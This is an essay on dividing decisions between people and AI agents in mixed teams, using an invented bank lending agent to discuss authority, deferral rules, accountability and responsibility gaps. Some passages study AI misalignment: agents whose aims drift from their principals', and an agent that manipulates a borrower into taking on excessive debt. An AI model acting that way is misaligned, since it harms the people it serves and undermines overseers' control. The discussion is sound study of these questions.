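# Relational ethics in human–AI collaboration: deciding who acts, when and why in mixed teams

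## What it means to divide action between people and AI

People and AI systems that each carry out parts of a shared task form a mixed team. Someone has to decide which tasks and decisions go to which people and systems, and the result is the team's allocation. Writers disagree about what makes an allocation good. Some look at how well the work turns out, and others at whether a person stays in control of it. A third group works in relational ethics, a family of views in which duties arise from the relationships between particular people. This group looks at what the team's members and the people it serves owe one another.

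A bank's lending team, for example, might use an AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps without asking permission at each one. The agent receives every application for a small-business loan, collects missing documents, checks the figures and estimates the risk. It decides clear cases within limits that the manager has set. It defers the others to a loan officer, with a ranked list of options: refuse, lend a smaller sum against a guarantee, or lend the full amount. The officer reads as much of the file as time allows, sometimes meets the applicant, and signs the decision. The result affects the applicants, who had no say in these rules.

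The team is invented, but its parts exist. First Internet Bank uses AI agents in its compliance review of applications for US Small Business Administration loans. The review used to take eight to ten hours and now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). At TD, a Canadian-American bank, an agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, according to Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026). Other systems approve or refuse the loan itself. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed five bank workers who had to explain such decisions to customers.

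### Four questions about one application

Suppose a baker asks a bank for a loan to open a second shop. Four questions come up before the bank replies. Who carries out each step? Who holds the decision right, meaning the recognised entitlement to settle a question for the team? When may one member step in on another's work? What justifies the arrangement?

One party can easily carry out a task while another makes the decision. The agent may gather the baker's bank statements for an officer to assess, or an officer may phone the baker with a refusal that the agent decided on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, accordingly treat delegation as more than splitting up a job, because authority, responsibility and accountability move with the task. They also point out that an AI system can delegate to a person. The agent does this when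 it fills an officer's queue for the day.

Having a decision right is also narrower than being "in charge." *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that applies readily to a bank, ties authority to particular actions, such as proposing, executing, approving, stopping and reassigning. The agent might be allowed to propose a refusal and ask the baker for another document, the officer to approve or refuse the loan, and only the manager to take a class of loans away from the agent. Reassigning is itself one of these actions, so someone must hold the right to do it.

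A recommendation can also be given partial weight. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) separates what an AI system recommends from how much authority the recommendation gets. The final action in Dixon's model is a weighted average of the system's proposal and one from an independently validated process, and the weight shifts as evidence about reliability comes in. Averaging works better for setting the size of a loan than for deciding whether to approve it, but the separation applies to both decisions. A manager can believe that the agent is probably right about the baker and still require that someone read its verdict before it takes effect.

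Intervention means interrupting, correcting or taking over. An officer might reopen a refusal that the agent issued, or the agent might hold up an officer's approval because two documents conflict. It matters a good deal whether anyone can undo the step. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade, than over reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A refusal that is reversible on paper becomes irreversible in practice if the baker loses the lease on the shop before an officer reopens the file.

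The reason behind an allocation is the easiest of the four to leave unstated, but it determines when the allocation should change. Two banks might have identical rules that assign doubtful files to officers, but for different reasons. If the first bank does this because officers judge those files more accurately than its model, it should reassign the files once a model becomes more accurate than the officers. The second bank does it because it owes doubtful applicants a hearing from someone who can take in an unusual story, and that reason would still hold with a more accurate model.

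People who write for practitioners raise similar questions. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says that banks must determine the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene, as well as what an agent can do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds the questions of who authorises a system's use, whose interests its decisions serve and who can challenge those decisions.

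### Authority on paper and authority in fact

Even if a rulebook gives the officer the last word on the baker's loan, the officer may not control the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew the distinction that most later writers use. Formal authority is the right to decide under a contract, rule or job description. Real authority is effective control over what happens. For instance, shareholders formally control a board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

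What separates the two, in their account, is information. A superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each chooses how much costly effort to put into finding out. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she likes best. If she has not, and the subordinate has, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. She therefore controls the outcome with probability *E*, and he controls it with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, though she signs every time. Her expected return is

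*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation, and *α*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her.

Here the loan officer is the superior and the agent is the subordinate. The agent reads every page of every file, so *e* is close to 1, and its share of real authority is close to 1 − *E*. That share grows whenever the officer has more files to review, even if the rules stay the same. It also grows as the agent improves, because the benefit of a little more checking, (1 − *αe*)*B* in the model, shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and closer to the superior's aims. Signing a good agent's files unread is therefore a sensible use of the officer's time on most days, but it becomes a problem if the officer has overestimated *α*.

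Ranking the options adds to this. The officer may choose freely from the agent's list, but the list leaves out a loan whose repayments start after the slow winter months, which might suit the baker's business best. An officer who had read the bank statements might think of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* makes the general point that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without having the right to give final approval.

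A signature can matter more than this. Aghion and Tirole note that their result depends on the payoffs. If some proposals would leave the superior worse off than doing nothing, as bad loans would, she can withhold approval until the subordinate has shown that the proposal is not one of them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets out what that takes in practice, and calls human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate.

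The 1997 model was about people and applies imperfectly to software. Its main argument for giving authority away is that a subordinate who expects to be overruled investigates less. Being overruled does not make software investigate less, but it might have that effect on an officer. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a result that an employer may hold back from delegating to an AI system, even a more accurate one, because delegating gives staff less incentive to invest in their own judgement. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reject the assumption that an AI agent has interests of its own for a contract to align. They replace it with misalignment and drift, in which the agent's dispositions depart from what the person in charge intended. A manager can ask a new employee whether she understands why a rule matters and correct her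 if she does not, but they argue that nobody can count on such a conversation to change how an AI agent will behave.

Some of the real authority may lie outside the bank. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that the vendor of a commercial model limits in advance which recommendations it will produce, and that a customer's instructions can move it only within those limits. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, compared an openly available model before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The tests used constructed management dilemmas, so they don't show how often a lender would run into the limits. They do show that when a manager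 writes the rules and an officer signs, a company that neither has dealt with may already have narrowed the choice.

### Responsible, answerable, accountable

Everyday speech uses these words interchangeably. In a mixed team they can pick out different people.

Responsibility can be forward-looking, as a duty that comes with a role, or backward-looking, as the question of whose failing a harm was. Baum and colleagues illustrate the duty with a driver, who must guard against collisions, and a surgeon, who must guard against harm in the operation. They follow the philosopher R. A. Duff in holding that the backward-looking question depends on the forward-looking duty, so one first asks what a person's role required and then whether the person did it.

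Answerability is narrower. The answerable person is the one others can ask for reasons and who owes those reasons to the people affected. Baum and colleagues distinguish answerability from blame. An officer may owe the baker an explanation without having done anything wrong.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether the last condition belongs in the definition, but Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, so a bank that consults bakers before it buys the agent has done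 something useful but has not yet made itself accountable to them. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI systems and concludes that too many fail it because people cannot question them, discuss their conduct with them or sanction them.

Suppose the bank refuses the baker's application because the agent ranked it low for a gap in income during an illness. The manager wrote the rule that counts such gaps against applicants, and was responsible for making sure it treated people sensibly. The officer signed the refusal, so the officer takes the baker's call and has to answer for the decision. The bank is accountable to the regulator, which will examine the bank if it investigates at all. Responsibility, answerability and accountability therefore fall to three different parties, and the officer, whom the baker can reach, has the least power to put things right.

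Lee and colleagues found something very similar when they interviewed sixteen US workers in healthcare, finance and management. The clinicians still made the final decision and took responsibility for it. In the banks, an automated system approved or refused loans, and staff dealt with the customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer recalled having no explanation to give two friends in very similar situations, one of whom was approved and the other refused. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, and they had few ways to record them. The researchers call this pattern accountability–authority asymmetry. They count anyone who must explain a decision or absorb its consequences as accountable. In the narrower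 terms above, the interviews best document answerability without authority. The study included only five bank workers, recruited through mailing lists and flyers, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but their accounts are specific enough to make it hard to dismiss as purely theoretical.

### Where the positions part

Allocating work between people and AI also changes people's relationships, which a list of tasks and rights leaves out. If the agent takes over the first conversation with every applicant, the officer no longer gets to know the baker, who then has nobody familiar to call in a bad winter. Relationships between coworkers can also weaken. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that there was much less contact with managers and other workers since an automated system had begun assigning the work, and that this was a loss. Relational ethics starts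 from changes of this kind. Its sources include care ethics, which centers on the needs of particular others, and work on relational norms, the expectations that come with a kind of relationship, such as lender and borrower.

There are three competing approaches to the four questions. One is to give each task to whichever person or system does it best. Another is to keep a person in control of the decisions that matter and answerable for them. The relational approach is to start with what the people involved owe one another and divide the work accordingly.

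All three can accept an agent that chases missing tax returns. They disagree about whether an AI system can be a teammate or is only equipment that a team uses, and about when it should act alone, ask first or step in. They also expect different things from a human with the final say. When a mixed team does harm, they disagree about who should be held responsible, and some philosophers suspect that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Another dispute is whether efficiency targets weaken attention to other reasons for acting, such as care and accountability. Somebody also has to decide how to divide the work, whether that is the manager, the vendor, the officers or, conceivably, the applicants.

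By late 2026 these had become practical questions in many workplaces. Agents plan and carry out long tasks, and Baum and colleagues observe that a person who reviewed every action would lose the benefit of delegating. Software firms have also begun to move agents from private exchanges with one user into shared workspaces. Slack's new product puts coding agents into channels where whole teams can watch, steer and review their work (Nuñez, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, 2026). OpenAI followed with a hub for work projects and personal agents (Holt, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, 2026). Several people can steer an agent in a shared channel, and unless the team has agreed who has the right to decide, the agent may follow whichever message came last. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri and colleagues (2026) report that a persistent agent in several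 teams at a large technology company disrupted unspoken rules of working together and left staff negotiating what kind of colleague, if any, it was.

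## The case for giving each task to whoever does it best

The case for allocating work by performance starts with the people the work affects. A wrong refusal can keep the baker from opening a second shop, and a wrong approval can leave the baker with a debt the business can't repay. If the bank knows which member of its team makes the fewest of these mistakes but gives the file to another, more people will come to harm. Those who hold this view accept that the choice might be justified, but they insist that it needs a better reason than custom or a general feeling that a person ought to be involved.

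This view answers all four questions about the baker's application by comparing expected results. Whoever has the lowest expected loss on a step should carry it out and have the right to decide it. Another member should step in when the improvement would outweigh any losses from stepping in, and better results justify the arrangement. The view does not favour machines as such. If officers were more accurate on every kind of file, the bank should keep the agent away from lending decisions.

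### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The idea is much older than today's AI. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed judgement and improvisation among the things people do better than machines, and speed, force and repetition among the things machines do better. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that allocates tasks, traces the use of comparative advantage in this field back to Fitts.

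Being better at a task is called an absolute advantage. Comparative advantage matters when the better party is short of time. An officer who is better than the agent at both paperwork and judging unusual businesses should still leave the paperwork to the agent if her lead is larger in judging businesses. This argument for dividing the work is weaker for officers when the agent is better at both tasks, because a bank can run extra copies of the agent cheaply and has little need to save its time for one of them.

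A list of this kind assigns each task wholly to one side. Thomas Sheridan's levels of automation replaced that choice with a scale from full human control to full computer control. At one intermediate level, the computer suggests an action and waits for approval. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied such levels separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the baker's file, the bank might automate the document gathering and most of the risk analysis but leave the decision to an officer. According to Pelechano and colleagues, the right level in the 2000 paper depends on the system's reliability and the person's workload.

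An early objection was that work does not divide cleanly into tasks that a manager can assign separately. An officer who phones the baker about a missing invoice may learn on the same call that the oven broke in March, which explains a bad quarter. If the agent sends an automated request instead, the officer later has less information to judge. Dividing the work by stage does not solve this problem, because how someone gathers information affects what anyone can conclude from it later.

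The division can also change how good people are at their share, so a manager who follows a list of who is better at what can make that list out of date. Tomašev and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the paradox of automation, in which machines take over the routine work and people keep the difficult exceptions, which they handle with less and less practice.

### Learning to defer

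Computer scientists have turned the performance view into a rule for single cases, known as learning to defer. A model decides a case unless its expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time. It passes the case on when

*A*(*x*) > *H*(*x*) + *c*

Here *x* is the information recorded about the case. *A*(*x*) is the expected loss if the AI system decides, which is the probability of each kind of mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. *H*(*x*) is the expected loss if the person decides, and *c* is the cost of the person's time, in the same units. The rule differs from having the AI system request help whenever its confidence is low, because the system should still decide a low-confidence case if the person would probably do worse.

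Learning here means estimating *A* and *H* from past cases, so a developer needs to know which decisions were right. This is particularly hard for lenders, because a bank that refuses the baker never finds out whether the baker would have repaid. It can therefore identify mistaken approvals from its records far more easily than mistaken refusals.

Suppose the lending team has good estimates anyway. Of 1,000 files, 900 are standard and 100 are unusual. The agent errs on 2% of the standard files and 20% of the unusual ones, while the officers err on 5% and 10%.

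| Expected errors | Agent decides all | Officers decide all | Agent takes standard files, officers take unusual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 standard files | 18 | 45 | 18 |
| 100 unusual files | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 55 | 28 |

Sending unusual files to an officer prevents one error per ten files on average. If each error costs $20,000, the bank should be willing to spend up to $2,000 of an officer's time on each unusual file. It should not send officers the standard files even if their time were free, because officers would make more mistakes on those files than the agent does.

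Dividing the work still helps when some files are sorted wrongly. If 30 of the unusual files look standard and stay with the agent, the team makes 31 errors instead of 28. Loss of practice is more dangerous. If the officers' error rate on unusual files rises from 10% to 20% because they no longer see ordinary ones, the team makes 38 errors, as many as the agent alone. An improved agent could also make the officers redundant under this rule. If it erred on only 10% of unusual files, it would make 28 errors by itself and use none of the officers' time.

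### What the error count leaves out

Having officers decide every file results in 27 more wrong decisions per thousand than the split does. That is a serious drawback, and people who appeal to the human touch often overlook it. Still, the table covers only errors and gives them all equal weight.

An applicant whose standard file is refused may want to know why. The agent can supply the factors behind its score, but the officer who takes the call has never read the file and can do little more than repeat them. The applicant may also want to appeal, and someone would then have to review the file again. Such reviews would take time but would probably catch some of the agent's 18 errors. The table includes neither the time spent on reviews nor the errors they would catch.

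It is also unclear who is accountable for those 18 errors, since no person saw the files. The officers weren't careless, because the rule required them to leave those files alone. The manager can defend the rule because a 2% error rate is lower than 5%. That is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't explain to a wrongly refused applicant what happened in their case.

The agent's errors may also be more alike than the officers'. Officers have different habits and blind spots, whereas one agent may make the same mistake about everybody whose income dipped during an illness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on a few underlying models makes failures correlated. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses might then be wrongly refused by the next. But once somebody notices a shared cause, the bank can correct it for everyone.

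A defender of the rule can reply that all of this should be counted in the losses. The bank could assign a loss to each refusal that no person can explain and add it to *A*(*x*), so that officers read more of the files heading for refusal. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks explanations are undervalued in the table, but it does not satisfy someone who thinks the bank *owes* refused applicants a hearing, whatever the officer's time costs.

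### Delegating to a partly misaligned agent

The table assumes that the agent and the bank agree on what counts as an error, but they may not. An agent trained to avoid defaults might refuse sound but unconventional businesses that the bank would like to serve. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it makes sense to delegate to such an agent, weighing the accuracy of its beliefs, the alignment of its aims with those of the principal (the person who delegates), and its reach, meaning the options and situations open to it. The principal here is also uncertain how well the agent's aims match their own, whereas Aghion and Tirole's superior knew how closely her subordinate's interests matched hers.

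Take first an agent that shares the principal's values exactly. If she is willing to hand over any decision whatever, she must expect its choice to turn out at least as well as any option she could pick herself, on every possible menu of options. Herrmann and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues, which proves that this holds exactly when she "totally trusts" the agent:

*E*[*X* | the agent's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*

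*E* is the principal's own expectation, *X* is any quantity that matters to her, and *t* is any threshold. If she learns that the agent expects a loan to earn at least $5,000, she must then expect at least $5,000 too. The same must hold for every quantity and threshold, which is already a great deal of trust.

Differences in values make the condition even stricter. If the principal would prefer one act to another after learning everything about the agent's beliefs and aims, the agent must prefer it too. This is because delegating everything includes delegating the decisions on which they disagree. If the bank would rather lend to a business with a seasonal dip and the agent would rather refuse, some possible decision depends on that difference, and the bank does worse by delegating it. One such disagreement rules out universal delegation, however good the agent is at other decisions.

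A principal who hands over a chosen task can accept disagreements with the agent that never arise in that task or that do her little harm. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of bets on rain. The principal thinks rain has a 50% chance. She also believes the agent is badly underconfident, putting the chance at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when rain is impossible. The agent would therefore turn down a 90-cent bet that pays $1 if it rains, even when rain is certain. The principal would have taken that bet, because she knows what the agent's 60% means. She should still let the agent handle all her bets on rain, because on average it does no worse than she would on her own at any price, and it does better at prices near 50 cents.

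For a limited task, then, the principal only has to compare two expected losses:

*L*(agent's decisions) ≤ *L*(principal's decisions)

Each *L* adds up the bad gambles the party would accept and the good ones it would refuse, weighting each by its worth to the principal and how likely it is to come up. The comparison resembles learning to defer, except that the principal makes it in advance for a whole class of decisions.

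The choice of who should decide can be close. In another of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Her best strategy is to always open it, and she earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but his own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, at random. If Bob decides, Alice earns an average of about 1.92 over the twelve equally likely combinations. His better information almost makes up for his different payoff, but she should keep the decision.

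Reach complicates the comparison, because an agent with more options also faces different decisions. An agent that can search every product the bank sells may find the loan with seasonal repayments that would suit the baker, and this benefit could outweigh some misalignment. But more reach can also do damage. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that AI systems may have and people lack. An agent that negotiates loan terms might talk the baker into borrowing more than the shop can support.

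The model assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and have consistent beliefs, but real AI systems often don't. Herrmann and colleagues answer that opacity and inconsistency only make matters harder. If universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment from an agent that fits these assumptions, it should require at least as much from one that doesn't. For the bank, this supports giving the agent a bounded class of files. It also makes a good record on those files weak evidence for letting the agent set lending policy, where a difference in aims that hardly mattered before could affect every applicant.

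### Choosing the tasks to hand over

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features of a task that affect whether and how to delegate it. Besides reversibility, the list includes two that bear directly on lending, verifiability and subjectivity. Verifiability is how hard it is to check the result and how many resources that takes. Anyone can check the agent's total of the baker's deposits, but its forecast that a second shop will draw customers may take years to prove right or wrong. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference rather than fact. For a subjective task, a person has to specify what counts as a good result, usually over several rounds of feedback.

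They use these features to derive a procedure they call contract-first decomposition. The delegator hands over a piece of work only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise breaks it into smaller pieces. "Assess this application" fails the test, while "check whether the deposits match the tax return" passes it. This works well for much of a loan file, but the bank still has to decide at the end whether this person's plan deserves its money. It is hard to see how dividing that question would produce anything an automated check could settle. The old objection to Fitts's lists applies here too.

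Their framework also allows for goals other than accuracy. A delegator trades off cost, speed, quality, privacy and uncertainty, and may also try to preserve human skill. They suggest occasionally giving people work that an efficient allocator would send to AI, to keep them in practice. In the lending team, moving 50 of the standard files to officers would add an expected 1.5 errors. The move would still reduce total errors if the practice prevented a rise of more than 1.5 percentage points in the officers' error rate on unusual files.

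While Tomašev and colleagues offer a design proposal, Pelechano and colleagues built an allocator and ran it in simulation. HAAS, short for Human–Artificial-Intelligence Adaptive Symbiosis, first scores how well a task suits AI:

0.35*r* + 0.25*d* + 0.20(1 − *c*) + 0.10(1 − *a*) + 0.10(1 − *h*)

Each letter is a score from 0 to 1: *r* for repetitiveness, *d* for technical depth, *c* for creativity, *a* for ambiguity and *h* for human interaction. Writing boilerplate code scores 0.76, while interviewing a client about what a program should do scores 0.23. The five possible arrangements range from a person working alone to AI working alone. A layer of rules removes any that the organisation forbids, and a learning algorithm then picks one of the rest. The algorithm learns from a reward that combines quality, time, cost and the person's well-being.

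Pelechano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated scenarios in software and manufacturing, and giving every task to AI came out best in all eight. In the standard software scenario, AI alone took 16.6 hours per work cycle and cost €155, while a person alone took 42.1 hours and cost €2,106. These figures largely reflect the researchers' assumptions. They priced human work at €50 an hour and AI at €2, and used a formula to generate the quality of each result, so the test can't establish that AI does such work better in a real company.

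Well-being carried 40% of the reward in the standard scenarios, yet AI alone still did best there. Fatigue was the largest component of well-being, and people who are given no tasks don't get tired. The simulation also included penalties for lost skill and for exclusion from valuable work, but removing the feedback from lost skill made almost no difference over the eight cycles of the main test. The lending example suggests that over a longer period, lost skill could determine which arrangement does best.

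HAAS is more informative about rules, because Pelechano and colleagues compared five levels of strictness, from no rules to very strong ones. Having no rules worked best in four scenarios and strong rules in the other four. In standard manufacturing, strong rules cut the cost per batch from €147 to €139 and reduced fatigue, mostly by moving work from AI alone to AI with a person validating the result. Over sixteen cycles, moderate rules did better than none in both standard scenarios. Limits on AI can therefore improve results even by the standards of the performance view, though this has only been shown in a simulation so far, and how strict the limits should be depends on the work.

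### Evidence from medical diagnosis

Some of the most striking current evidence for the performance view comes from medicine, where AI has been compared with real people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in October alongside a paper in *Science*, announced a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. A simulated panel of clinical experts guides these choices.

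On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The system's lead was larger on the hard cases, at 47 percentage points, than on the typical ones, at 33. In the lending example, by contrast, people kept the advantage on unusual files. A manager who reserves the hard diagnostic cases for people may be giving them the work on which they trail the system most.

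The choice of physicians weakens that conclusion somewhat. They were generalists, and hospitals usually refer cases like these to specialists or a multidisciplinary team, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. The comparison did not include specialists, so how a team of them would have done is unknown. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, had criticised an earlier version of the test, in which 21 physicians worked without textbooks or colleagues and scored 20% against the system's 85.5%. The later test answers part of that criticism by letting physicians use references, which raised their score but left it far below the system's. IT之家 also reports that much of the system's gain came from better underlying models, so an allocation based on this year's error rates may need revising at the next release.

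Simulated cases also leave out much of what a doctor does. A published case has a settled answer and a written record, so anyone who asks the right question gets the information, but a real patient may forget or hide a symptom, or refuse a test. Diagnosis is only part of care, and EconoTimes notes that the study did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier test on real emergency records from Beth Israel, a hospital in Boston. An AI model outperformed two experienced physicians overall across three points between triage and admission. The model had only the electronic records and the limited information that the physicians had at the time. This addresses the worry that AI does well only on tidy textbook cases. But hospital staff had already examined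 the patients and recorded their findings, so the test compared AI with physicians only at analysing information, in the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly while physicians evaluate them independently.

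## The case for keeping a person in control and answerable

If a later version of the agent made fewer mistakes than the officers on every kind of file, then under the performance view it could decide all 1,000 applications. Many people would still object, even if they accepted the figures. They think a person should control a decision that matters this much to the baker, and that someone at the bank should have to answer for it.

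This control view allows a lot of automation. The agent can collect documents and estimate risks as long as some person has the right to decide, can step in, and can explain the result. Two arguments support it. The first is that if nobody controls what the agent does, it may be unfair to blame anybody when it does harm. The second is that another human being may owe the applicant a decision, or at least reasons. A bank could address the first concern but not the second if it made a manager responsible for the agent's conduct but gave the baker nobody to talk to.

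### The responsibility gap

The argument from blame goes back to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer meets this condition.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither of them can predict or control everything it does.
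4. It would therefore be unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it causes.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
6. For some harms, then, there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

The second step depends on something like an operating manual. By specifying what a device does in normal use, the manufacturer hands control of it to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer.

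Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this particular wait. The designers could not have removed every such error in advance either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias adds that a statistic about how well most elevators perform does not settle who is responsible for one that fails.

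Step 3 needs adjusting if the lending agent's model stays the same between updates. Matthias points out that even then, nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, so its designers have to infer it from tests. The bank can test the agent on thousands of old files and still not cover every combination of circumstances the next applicant might present.

Matthias rejects the remedy of having a person check each result from a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine.

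Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets, and says more about why the machine cannot be held responsible. Imagine that an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have warned the army of this risk, or the system may have learned to act in ways they never intended. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison is fair for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but less so the more a weapon makes its own choices. Holding the machine responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that others could take seriously.

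Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be blamed. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

Giving a human the final decision does not necessarily settle who is to blame for a mistake. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. An officer who signs a refusal because of the agent's risk estimate is in much the same position. The officer has more time to think, but perhaps no better way to check the estimate.

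### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

When lending software goes wrong, somebody has often been careless. A manager who introduced the agent without checking how it treats gaps in income can't excuse the result by saying that the agent was unpredictable. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues similarly that an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame if it injures someone, even though she could not have predicted the particular accident. The same goes for recklessness and malice. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where everyone took due care. Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to specify what other conduct would deserve blame with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one.

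If Königs is right, there is less reason to fear that responsibility gaps will encourage carelessness, because careless people would still face blame, punishment and claims for damages. He also suggests that it may be fair to make people pay for harm that was not their fault, so a bank that had tested its agent thoroughly might still owe some compensation to a baker it wrongly refused.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly a dispute about words, since Königs had already granted that if "gap" meant a *problematic* absence of responsibility, his claim would be that there are no gaps. Champagne makes a better point about due care, which requires foreseeing and limiting risks. Nobody can do that for a machine that truly makes its own decisions, however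 conscientious its builders are.

But Champagne uses "autonomy" in a strict sense, close to free will, and says nobody has yet built a robot that has it. By that standard, a lending agent whose behaviour the bank can test and restrict does not create a gap. Champagne's remedy is that companies should publicly accept the consequences of a system's conduct before they release it, which would still be useful for the lending agent.

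Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), summarises Tigard's case as a dilemma. If blame fits a human, there is no gap. There is also no gap if blame fits neither a human nor the machine, because the demand to blame someone was then mistaken.

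That seems right about blame, but a refused applicant may want other things. Danaher cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes five possible gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to explain a harm publicly, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay compensation. There may also be nobody with a duty to prevent harm, and nobody who tries to develop the habit of taking responsibility. A bank can do something about most of these by naming an officer who must explain refusals, setting money aside for compensation and giving the manager a duty to monitor the agent. But it cannot make someone blameworthy by appointing them, because blaming people for what they could not control is the unfairness Matthias wanted to avoid.

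Some philosophers, including Kiener (2025), argue that many agents are responsible when AI causes harm, rather than too few. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces part of the disagreement to a dispute, much older than AI, over how much reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude should matter in a theory of responsibility.

Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps, namely those that arise when machines make tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and some wrong remains whatever one decides. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had too few ventilators for their patients. People can pretend that there was no real conflict, pass the choice to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Passing the choice to another person moves the distress to them, while passing it to a machine spares everyone, but only if people then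 stop looking for someone to hold responsible. Danaher would allow this only with reliable systems that weigh the competing considerations, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

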